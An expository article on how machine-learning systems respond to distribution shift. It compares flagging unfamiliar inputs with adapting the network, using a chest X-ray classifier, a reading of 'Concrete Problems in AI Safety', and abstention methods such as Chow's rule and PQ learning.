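# Adapting Neural Networks to Distribution Shift Instead of Only Detecting It

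## Distribution shift and the two ways to respond to it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It matters because engineers usually measure a neural network's accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and that accuracy carries over to another source only as far as the two sources are similar. When they differ, the people who run the network can broadly respond in two ways. They can flag inputs that look unfamiliar or unreliable, so that a person or a cautious fallback handles them, or they can adapt the network so that it answers the new inputs well.

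The running example is a classifier that takes a chest X-ray, x, and predicts a diagnosis, y. One hospital supplies the labeled training scans, and another uses the trained classifier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of transfer in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 radiographs from three American institutions. They trained a neural network on pooled scans from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without. The AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the same two institutions and 0.815 on scans from Indiana University, the third institution.

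Part of that 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals rather than from detecting pneumonia. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the scans carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking scans by hospital alone reached 0.861. Networks could easily learn such a rule, since one that Zech and colleagues trained identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH scans. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, and the confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Two other networks, each trained at a single institution, did about as well in Indiana as at their own institution, but with so few positive cases the comparison could easily have missed a moderate drop.

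### Four kinds of shift

Write p0(x,y) for the training distribution, meaning the probability that the training hospital yields image x together with correct diagnosis y, and p*(x,y) for the same quantity at the hospital that uses the classifier. Distribution shift means that p0 and p* differ. Either one factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of a diagnosis given the image, and p(x|y) is the probability of an image given the diagnosis. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

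In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The new hospital's scanner produces darker or grainier images, but a radiologist would still give each one the same diagnosis. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists the usual causes as faulty sensors or software, conditions outside what the designers expected, and skewed sampling of the training data. The shift hurts a classifier even though the correct answers stay the same, because the network learns only an approximation of p0(y|x), and training does little to constrain that approximation for images the training hospital almost never produced.

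The scanner example is also slightly idealised. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguish "acquisition shift", where the equipment changes, from "population shift", where the patients change, and match only population shift to covariate shift. A bad enough scanner hides faint signs of disease, which changes p(y|x) too. Treating a new scanner as covariate shift is reasonable as long as the images still show what a radiologist needs.

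**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed. An epidemic, for example, can make pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on a scan. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of pneumonia for a given scan still changes. Suppose a hazy patch is ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. At Indiana's pneumonia rate of 1.0%, a patient with the patch has pneumonia with probability 0.010 × 10 / (0.010 × 10 + 0.990), or about 9%. At Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%, the probability is about 84%.

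**Concept shift** is a change in the right answer for the same input. The new hospital uses a different diagnostic standard, so the same scan counts as pneumonia at one hospital and not at the other. (Under label shift p(y|x) also changes, but only because the mix of patients has changed; the definition of pneumonia has not.) Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that this is the main obstacle in chest radiography. Where other groups had relabelled scans from the NIH collection, agreement with the original pneumonia labels was as low as 10% on the F1 score. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% means perfect agreement. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a tool should label its output "NIH Pneumonia" rather than "pneumonia".

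**Unknown-class inputs** belong to no class in the training data. COVID-19 was a clear example in early 2020, because p*(y) gave positive probability to a diagnosis that had zero probability under p0(y), and existing classifiers had no output for it. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a classifier for 14 findings through the first wave at a hospital system in Ontario. Its average AUC barely changed, but that average covered only the 14 old findings and did not measure performance on the new disease. A statistical comparison of incoming images and outputs with earlier ones did detect the change, after a delay.

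Real deployments mix these. The hospitals that Zech and colleagues compared differed in patients, pneumonia rates and labelling methods all at once.

### Softmax, confidence and entropy

Most methods for flagging and many for adapting start from a network's predicted probabilities. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With three classes,

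p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

where z_i is the logit for class i. Take a classifier that must choose between a normal scan, pneumonia and fluid around the lung, and give it one clear scan and one ambiguous scan:

| | Normal | Pneumonia | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan, logits | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Clear scan, probabilities | 0.047 | 0.936 | 0.017 |
| Ambiguous scan, logits | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
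| Ambiguous scan, probabilities | 0.329 | 0.402 | 0.269 |

The network predicts pneumonia both times. Its confidence, the largest of the three probabilities, is 0.936 for the clear scan and 0.402 for the ambiguous one. Entropy takes in the whole spread:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + p_3 ln p_3)

The entropy is about 0.27 for the clear scan and 1.09 for the ambiguous one, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three equal probabilities. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) uses both measures and rescales entropy to a 0–1 range, which would put these scans at roughly 0.25 and 0.99.

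Softmax probabilities must sum to one across the known classes, so softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these". A COVID-19 scan whose features resemble pneumonia more than the alternatives can score 0.936, just as the clear scan did. The position paper *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* gives the example of a cat-dog classifier, which may confidently misclassify an airplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. High confidence is evidence that the input fits one known class better than the others, but it is much weaker evidence that the input resembles the training data.

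### Many inputs, few labels

A hospital produces scans every day, but the correct diagnoses come later. Kore and colleagues explain that outcomes may take days, weeks or months to become clear, specialists charge for their time, and software that extracts labels from written reports can make mistakes when the patients change. So the receiving hospital can estimate p*(x) quite well but knows little about p*(y|x). Much of the research therefore concerns test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed network using only the unlabelled inputs it receives.

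Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal every shift. A new diagnostic standard, for example, may leave the images unchanged, so examining them would not detect it. Different shifts can also leave similar traces. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a change in image quality can affect a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease rates. The better signal also depends on the type of shift. With 250 mammography exams, comparing the classifier's outputs caught only 25% of the changes in scanner mix, while comparing image features from trained networks caught at least 80%. The outputs were the better signal for changes in disease rates.

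### What each response does in the four cases

Flagging works on the input and leaves the network frozen, with its parameters as they were at the end of training; the system may then decline to answer at all (abstention). Adapting changes the network or its outputs. For the X-ray classifier the two come out like this:

| Case | Flagging | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner (covariate shift) | Sends many readable scans to radiologists: safe, but the classifier loses much of its use | Can recover accuracy, since the old diagnoses still fit the new images |
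| Epidemic (label shift) | Catches little, since each single scan looks familiar | Can correct the probabilities for the new disease rate |
| New diagnostic standard (concept shift) | Catches nothing if the images look the same | Needs labels made under the new standard |
| New disease (unknown class) | Hands the scan to a person, which is the right outcome | Cannot name the disease without labels and a new output; may push the scan towards a known diagnosis |

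Adapting is better in the top two rows and flagging is better in the bottom one, but the system often cannot determine which row applies, and a wrong guess can do harm. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for disease rates when the scanner has changed instead may drastically degrade the reliability of the classifier's probabilities.

Flagging has a similar problem, because the network may still be right about an unfamiliar input. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two chest X-ray networks only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor on the internal features flagged the change in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs never did. The intervention was artificial, but it proves that a detectable shift can be harmless.

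Even when labels are available, people disagree about how to respond to concept shift. Cohen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning (further training) on a hospital's own data because the network will probably learn local labelling habits that may not match what is in the image. This objection is strong if the aim is one classifier that detects the same disease everywhere, but weaker if a hospital has good reason for its own clinical standard and wants predictions to follow it.

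### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers often call unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution" (OOD), but they disagree on what the term covers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date "OOD detection" to 2017 and report that it centres on new classes, while researchers more commonly use covariate shift to test whether a network still classifies correctly. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog, and Li and Shelhamer likewise reserve "OOD" for unknown classes. But Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, apply the term to both new classes and covariate shift. They call new classes "concept/semantic shift", which conflicts with the meaning of concept shift given above.

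The disagreement affects results. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) write in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that earlier tests of detectors either left out covariate-shifted images or treated them as OOD, and that treating them as OOD rewards a detector for rejecting images the network should classify. Their COVID-19 benchmark uses class to decide which inputs a detector should accept. The training X-rays come from the Valencia region of Spain, and the detector should accept chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients in Hannover but reject X-rays of bones. Farquhar and Gal add in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that the loose term lets people believe their progress is general when it holds only in limited cases.

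From here on, a *shifted known-class input* is an input whose class is in the training data but whose appearance has changed, and an *unknown-class input* is an input whose class is absent from the training data. "Out-of-distribution" appears only in titles and quotations.

### The corruption benchmarks

Most experiments on adaptation use photographs instead of X-rays, and two test sets recur. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and distorted them by algorithm to make ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. There are 15 corruptions:

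- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Adding snow to a photo of a cat doesn't change its label, and every class keeps its share of the images, so the benchmarks isolate covariate shift about as cleanly as a test can. They contain no label shift, concept shift or unknown classes unless an experimenter adds them. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corruptions for testing only and discouraged training on them, because testing a network on fog after training it on fog reveals little about how it would handle a new distortion.

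Their summary score, mean corruption error, adds up a network's errors over the five severities of a corruption, divides by the total for AlexNet (an older network), and averages over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a standard network in later experiments, scored 76.7%. On clean images the ratio was 55% (23.9% error against AlexNet's 43.5%), so ResNet-50 lost much of its advantage under corruption. Adaptation studies more often report plain accuracy or error at severity 5, the harshest. In Li and Shelhamer's CIFAR-10 experiments, the unadapted network's accuracy fell from 93.9% on clean images to 81.7% at that severity.

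These benchmarks are now less informative for models trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur and JPEG artefacts, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are familiar to models trained on them, and recent models' scores are levelling off near the top. It is unclear from the scores whether those models generalise better or were simply trained on the distortions. The benchmarks remain informative for networks trained only on clean ImageNet or CIFAR-10 images, because those networks have not seen the corruptions before.

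## What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed machine-learning systems. One of the five is distribution shift. The section on it asks for good performance on new data, but it contains little about changing a model after deployment and much more about recognising when a model is likely to be wrong. It therefore only partly supports crediting the paper with the idea that networks should adapt to new data rather than merely detect it.

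"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its recurring example. Harsh chemicals that work on a factory floor could do a lot of damage in an office, and a robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. In another example, an agent overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of power. These systems have the right goal, but their training data did not prepare them for the situation, and nothing warns the people in charge. Safety checks that rely on a trained network can also fail without warning.

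### A goal with two parts

The formal setting is the one used above for the two hospitals: a model learns from p0 and then meets p*, with few or no new labels. Amodei and colleagues want the model to perform "reasonably" on p*, by which they mean two things:

1. it often performs well on p*;
2. it knows when it is performing badly, and ideally it then acts cautiously or asks a person.

A network can achieve either one without the other. If it misreads a tenth of the new hospital's scans, all with high confidence, it does well on the first part and fails the second. If it misreads half of them but reports low confidence on exactly those, it achieves only the second. The main experiment that Amodei and colleagues propose would count the latter as progress. They suggest training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it gives well-calibrated results, "if not necessarily good results",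 on noisy and accented speech. (When a well-calibrated system reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time.)

Neither part requires the model to change after training. A frozen network would satisfy both if it performed well on data from the new scanner and estimated its own uncertainty accurately.

### Well-specified models

The first group of methods assumes that we can describe the data correctly. Under covariate shift, engineers can reweight the training examples to resemble the new inputs, then retrain the model or estimate its error on p*. The weights become unreliable when p0 and p* are far apart.

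An alternative is to choose a well-specified model family, meaning one that contains the true relation between input and output. Suppose, for example, that the true relation is y = x², but the family contains only straight lines. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is y = x − 1/6, which predicts 1.83 at x = 2, where the right answer is 4. If the inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is y = 3x − 13/6. A family that included parabolas would have the same best curve for both ranges, and the only remaining worry would be whether the training data were sufficient to find it.

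A very flexible model family, such as large neural networks, is more likely to contain the true model. Amodei and colleagues doubt that flexibility is enough. Even if the family consisted of every possible computer program, a finite dataset could only select among programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes nature might be longer.

A more serious objection in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is that everything described so far assumes covariate shift. As with the new diagnostic standard above, nobody can check that assumption without labels from the new distribution.

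Other assumptions are easier to test. Under label shift, for example, the new scans must be some mixture of the old classes, each looking as it did before. If no mixture reproduces the new scans, the assumption is false, and the hospital can discover this without diagnosing any of them. But this approach needs a model of how each class generates its images, and Amodei and colleagues warn that such generative methods are even more fragile when the model is wrong.

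### Partially specified models

Since a fully correct model is probably out of reach, the second group of methods makes assumptions about some aspects of the data and leaves the rest open. The paper's example is linear regression:

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, with E[v|x] = 0

Let x describe a patient and y be the number of days the patient spends in hospital. The term ⟨w\*, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, and v is noise that averages zero for every kind of patient. The noise need not follow a bell curve, and it can be larger for some patients than for others. For any candidate weights w, the expected squared error is

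E[(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²] = E[⟨w\* − w, x⟩²] + E[v²]

The cross term disappears because v averages to zero at every x. The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when w = w\*, and the second does not depend on w. So w\* gives the smallest error whether most of the patients are thirty or eighty.

An analyst can find w\* by solving E[x(y − ⟨w\*, x⟩)] = 0, which gives one equation per weight. This is a simple case of the method of moments, which solves for unknowns by matching averages and does not need the full distribution. Econometricians have developed many such tools, which Amodei and colleagues thought machine learning had neglected.

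The example leaves the shape of the noise open, but it assumes that the average stay is linear in x and that w\* is the same at both hospitals. A second hospital that discharged everyone a day earlier would violate these assumptions. Amodei and colleagues ask whether partially specified models can scale to complex tasks or only yield simple or very cautious predictions. The example also involves no adaptation, because the weights learned at the first hospital are already the best ones for the second.

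The same group includes methods that estimate a model's error from unlabelled data. These could be useful even where accurate prediction is hopeless, since a large error estimate would then be correct.

### Training on several distributions

A less theoretical option is to train a model on many different distributions and hope that if it works on all of them, it will also work on a new one. One of the authors had found this to be true in speech recognition. The model is again frozen after training, though it has been trained on a broader range of data.

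Amodei and colleagues add that engineers should stress-test such a model on data substantially different from its training set. That has become harder because models trained on web data may already have seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. They also think it probably remains important to predict when an input is too novel for the model to answer well.

### What to do after detection

Amodei and colleagues then describe all of the methods above as focusing on "detecting when a model is unlikely to make good predictions". That is an odd description of reweighting and retraining, but it suggests they had the detection half of the goal most in mind. They next discuss what a system should do once it has detected a problem.

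The obvious response is to ask a person, but a system that is uncertain about a complex output, such as a long transcript, may not be able to determine which question would help. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask.

A second response is to switch to a conservative policy. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points to reachability analysis, which optimises performance while requiring that a known cautious policy can always bring the system back to a safe region. Its authors knew of no work that combined this with methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

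Agents that act in the world have more options. An agent could move closer to a speaker in a noisy room, try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first, or practise listening to accented speech. Only the practice would change how well the agent's perception handles the new distribution. Amodei and colleagues called this whole area exciting and mostly unexplored.

### A weaker contract

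"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also frames the problem more generally in terms of contracts, an idea from software design. A contract states what a component will do if certain conditions hold. Most machine-learning systems have an implicit contract that guarantees good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. This condition is rarely met and hard to check, so the contract gives users little assurance.

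A weaker contract has less demanding conditions, which makes it more useful to the person relying on it. For the X-ray classifier, it might guarantee good accuracy on any scanner, as long as a radiologist would still give each image the same diagnosis. In the regression example, the distribution of patients can change freely as long as the average stay for each kind of patient does not. Reachability analysis gives a different kind of contract, in which the system may perform badly but can always return to a safe state.

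A network that updates itself in use makes the contract harder to write. Its answer to a given scan depends on which scans came before, so the hospital needs a guarantee about both the original network and the update procedure.

### How far the text supports "adapt"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions adaptation to new data in three places. It discusses retraining on reweighted examples and agents that seek out relevant experience, and it notes near the end that estimating performance on a new distribution would let engineers "potentially adapt the model to that new situation". In that remark, adaptation is a further benefit of good error estimates, so it comes after detection and depends on it. The paper also mentions "model repair", which alters a trained model, but its purpose is to guarantee safety properties.

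Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", discussed that connection in more detail the same month. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) wrote that a method for estimating error without labels can also be used to adapt a model, by adjusting its parameters to minimize the estimated error. They added that this is impossible without some assumption about the new distribution.

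The summaries published that summer differ in emphasis. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) describes systems that are robust to change "or at least fail gracefully", and gives the example of a classifier that indicates its uncertainty. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote of a system that "recognizes, and behaves robustly" when in a new environment. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei said the aim was "to both detect and remedy" unfamiliar situations, but he then described the paper's content as recognising them and being suitably cautious.

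The early wording closest to "adapt" is in a trade press article, Dice's *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety* (2016), which asked whether AI can "effectively adjust its behavior, or at least shut down" without causing damage. None of these four accounts contrasts adapting with only detecting, and it is unclear who first attributed that contrast to the paper.

"Adapt as well as detect" would be a fair summary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). "Adapt rather than merely detect" overstates it, because that wording plays down detection, the half of the goal to which Amodei and colleagues gave more attention. It also implies that a model must adapt to perform well on new data, but several of their proposals would leave the model frozen.

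Adaptation predates "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Steinhardt and Liang trace reweighting to work from 2000. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety paper only for the importance of reliability in high-stakes decisions, and cites other research for methods that adapt a model.

### How researchers took up the two halves

Researchers took up detection first. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) cited Amodei and colleagues twice, once on classifiers that fail silently and once on why estimating when a model is in error matters for AI safety. Their example was a diagnostic model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a person. They proposed using a trained classifier's confidence as a warning signal,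 which doesn't improve its answers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) also cited Amodei and colleagues on the need for classifiers to account for uncertainty when given new kinds of inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, read the 2016 paper as a call for methods that are robust to distribution shift. They observe that it then became popular to detect shifted data instead of generalising to it, which they regard as a mistake. Their reading accurately describes the first half of the 2016 paper's goal, but the goal also included detection. Generalising also differs from adapting, because a network can generalise with its parameters fixed.

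John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, returned to the subject in a later research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divides the field into four areas and separates detecting distribution shift from adapting to it, placing adaptation under "robustness". Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because designers cannot anticipate everything during training, models will need to adapt to a changing world and learn from new experiences, preferably quickly. This is a much more direct request for adaptation than anything in the 2016 paper.

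Hendrycks and colleagues ask for defences against poisoned data encountered during deployment, meaning inputs that an attacker has designed to corrupt the system. A malicious scan can fool a frozen network without changing its parameters. If the network learns from its inputs, the same scan can also affect how it reads later scans.

Anomaly detection belongs to "monitoring", where it is meant to warn human operators and trigger a fail-safe policy. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that miss few anomalies and raise few false alarms, because operators who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. They also suggest that detectors should help distinguish negligible nuisances from potential hazards. In the chest X-ray experiment by Badea and colleagues, for example, the monitor flagged a change that had no effect on the network's answers.

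A more recent survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), tries to connect the two fields mathematically by pairing particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. Some links run one way, so a method for handling the shift also serves a safety goal. Others run both ways because the two problems have matching definitions, which lets researchers adapt methods for either problem to the other.

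One two-way link is between covariate shift and data pruning, which means training on a chosen subset of the data to save computing power. If the choice depends only on x, pruning deliberately creates a covariate shift, and the model should still work on the full dataset. The definitions match, but the benefit to safety is indirect. Liu and colleagues argue that cheaper training lets more researchers examine advanced models. This benefit is only distantly related to the cleaning robot example, and matching definitions do not show that a method prevents accidents.

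Other reviews again treat detection and adaptation together. Tamang and colleagues argue that methods for handling shift should account for both generalising and rejecting. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) describes detection as the first phase and proposes, as a direction for adaptation, a more automatic process that begins as soon as the detector identifies unfamiliar data.

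## Flagging unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Flagging can make a network safer to use without changing it, so engineers can test the network once before release. Declining to answer also makes possible a limit on wrong answers that holds however much the inputs change, provided the correct answer for each input stays the same. No such limit is possible if the system must answer every input.

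### From a score to a referral

A typical detector gives each input a score and refers the input to a person if the score crosses a threshold.

The simplest score is the network's confidence, which can work well even when the values themselves are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier of handwritten digits that gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. It usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so when a noise input was paired at random with a digit, confidence ranked the noise as more suspicious 90% of the time. They also tried a score similar to entropy, and its results were close to those of confidence.

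Energy is a score that uses the logits directly:

E = −ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

Higher energy suggests that an input is unfamiliar. The clear scan from the earlier example had logits of 1, 4 and 0, which give an energy of −4.07. Subtracting 3 from every logit raises the energy to −1.07 but doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so pneumonia stays at 0.936. Energy can therefore flag an input that provides only weak evidence for every class, even when softmax gives one class a high probability.

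Another approach measures how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this in units of normal variation:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the input's feature vector, μ is the average for one class, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class average. A gap of 2 is an ordinary one standard deviation for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but it is four standard deviations for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. A COVID-19 scan that scores 0.936 for pneumonia might still be far from every class average, but it might be close to one if the network never learned the features that distinguish COVID-19.

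Engineers can also train the network to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, added an "abstain" class and filled it with 100,000 miscellaneous images. The probability of the abstain class distinguished photographs of house numbers from the known CIFAR-10 classes with an AUROC of 99.5%, against 95.5% for a Mahalanobis detector. However, the extra class may only cover novelties that resemble the miscellaneous images. The AUROC on house numbers was only 87% when the known classes were the 100 in CIFAR-100, which gives this concern some support.

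The threshold usually comes from held-out training data. For example, a hospital might choose the value that flags 5% of familiar scans. It has no scans of new diseases, so it cannot set the threshold to catch 95% of them.

### Coverage, selective risk and AUROC

Here are ten invented scans in order of confidence. The network is always wrong about an unknown disease because it has no output for that disease.

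| Scan | Confidence | Disease | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | Known | Right |
| B | 0.95 | Known | Right |
| C | 0.93 | Known | Right |
| D | 0.90 | Unknown | Wrong |
| E | 0.86 | Known | Right |
| F | 0.84 | Known | Wrong |
| G | 0.72 | Known | Right |
| H | 0.61 | Unknown | Wrong |
| I | 0.55 | Known | Right |
| J | 0.42 | Unknown | Wrong |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%. With a threshold of 0.80, the system answers six scans and gets D and F wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 33%. With a threshold of 0.92, it answers three scans, all correctly.

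AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one unknown-disease scan and one known-disease scan in which the unknown-disease scan has lower confidence. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. D has lower confidence than three of the known-disease scans, H has lower confidence than six, and J has lower confidence than all seven, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 76%. It does not count the mistake on F, because F shows a known disease. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still let through many wrong answers about familiar classes.

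### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on what errors and referrals cost. Let c_e be the cost of an error, c_r the cost of a referral, and p the probability that the network's answer is wrong. Answering has an expected cost of p × c_e, and referring costs c_r. Referring is cheaper when

p > c_r / c_e

Chow's rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition. If an error is five times as bad as a referral, the system should abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds this threshold, so confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to an answer.

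A hospital that can't put a number on the harm of a missed diagnosis could instead set a maximum selective risk and answer as many scans as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's: rank the inputs by expected loss from an error, answer those below a cutoff, and, if necessary, decide at random whether to answer those exactly at the cutoff. The two solutions and Chow's differ only in how they set the cutoff.

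All of this requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In the table, a referral cost of 1 and an error cost of 5 give a confidence threshold of 0.80. That threshold leads to two errors and four referrals, for a total cost of 14, whereas a threshold of 0.92 would have reduced the total to 7. The rule went wrong mainly because the network estimated a 10% chance of error on scan D, when the true chance was 100%.

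### A guarantee under arbitrary shift

Suppose the training hospital treats only adults and the new one treats only children. Many classifiers may fit the adult scans perfectly but disagree about the children's, and the labelled data give no reason to prefer any of them. A learner that must classify every scan therefore cannot guarantee a low error rate on the children's scans, however many adult scans it trains on.

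Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed that a learner can have a guarantee if it may abstain. In their framework, PQ learning, the learner receives labelled examples from p0 and unlabelled ones from p*. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, the sum of these two quantities must be small:

- the share of all inputs from p* that the system answers wrongly;
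- the share of inputs from p0 that it rejects.

The limit on rejections rules out the trivial solution of never answering.

The guarantee holds for any distributions p0 and p*, but it assumes that the same function gives the correct labels under both and that this function belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Complexity here means the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A new diagnostic standard would break the first assumption by changing which labels are correct.

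Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled scans.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on the training scans but disagrees with it on many of the new scans that the system still accepts.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, then return to step 2. Stop when no such classifier remains.

The correct labelling function is one of the classifiers step 2 can find. If h were wrong on many of the accepted new scans, that function would disagree with h there while matching it on the training data, and the search would continue. So when the search stops, h can be wrong on only a few accepted new scans. The algorithm never rejects a training scan, so with enough data it also rejects few fresh scans from the training hospital.

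The guarantee requires extra data. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Rejectron's error and rejection rates shrink like √(d/n) with n training examples, compared with d/n for ordinary learning without shift. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no PQ learner can avoid the square root in general. They also proved that if the best classifier in the class has a small error rate η at both hospitals, errors and rejections cannot in general fall below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

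Nothing in the definition limits how many scans the system rejects at the new hospital. The limit there depends on the size of the shift:

rejections under p* ≤ rejections under p0 + TV(p0, p*)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the system rejects 1% of scans at the training hospital and TV is 0.3, it rejects at most 31% at the new one. If TV is 1, it may reject every scan.

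Low coverage also weakens the error guarantee, because PQ learning counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only 10% of the new hospital's scans, and 1% of all the scans receive a wrong answer, then one in ten of its answers is wrong.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on this. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs α. Their method considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses abstentions to minimise the worst cost that any of them could imply. The expected cost per input is at most

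α × TV(p0, p*) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

With α = 0.2, TV = 0.3 and the same d and n as before, the shift term is 0.06 and the learning term is less than 0.004. When the distributions do not overlap, the shift term is 0.2, which is the penalty for referring every scan. The learning term has no square root because this method does not have to keep rejections low at the training hospital.

Total variation distance can overstate the difficulty. If no kind of scan is more than k times as common at the new hospital as at the old one, Kalai and Kanade's bound holds without its abstention term, with the learning term multiplied by k.

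Both methods need a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. This restricts their use, but it also lets them detect an attacker who finds one image that the classifier misclassifies and submits it a thousand times. A detector that evaluates each input separately would accept every copy if it accepted the first.

### Rejecting the whole test set

PQ learning is hard to compute. Rejectron repeatedly needs the classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset, and finding it is intractable even for some simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore allowed the learner to reject the new data as a whole. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the algorithm must meet two conditions:

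- if it accepts, its classifier has a low error rate on the new distribution;
- if the inputs at the two hospitals have the same distribution, it accepts with high probability.

One algorithm compares the averages, variances and higher moments of the training inputs and the new inputs. If any differ too much, it rejects the new inputs. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. The algorithm is efficient for several standard classes of functions when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. It requires no assumptions about the new inputs.

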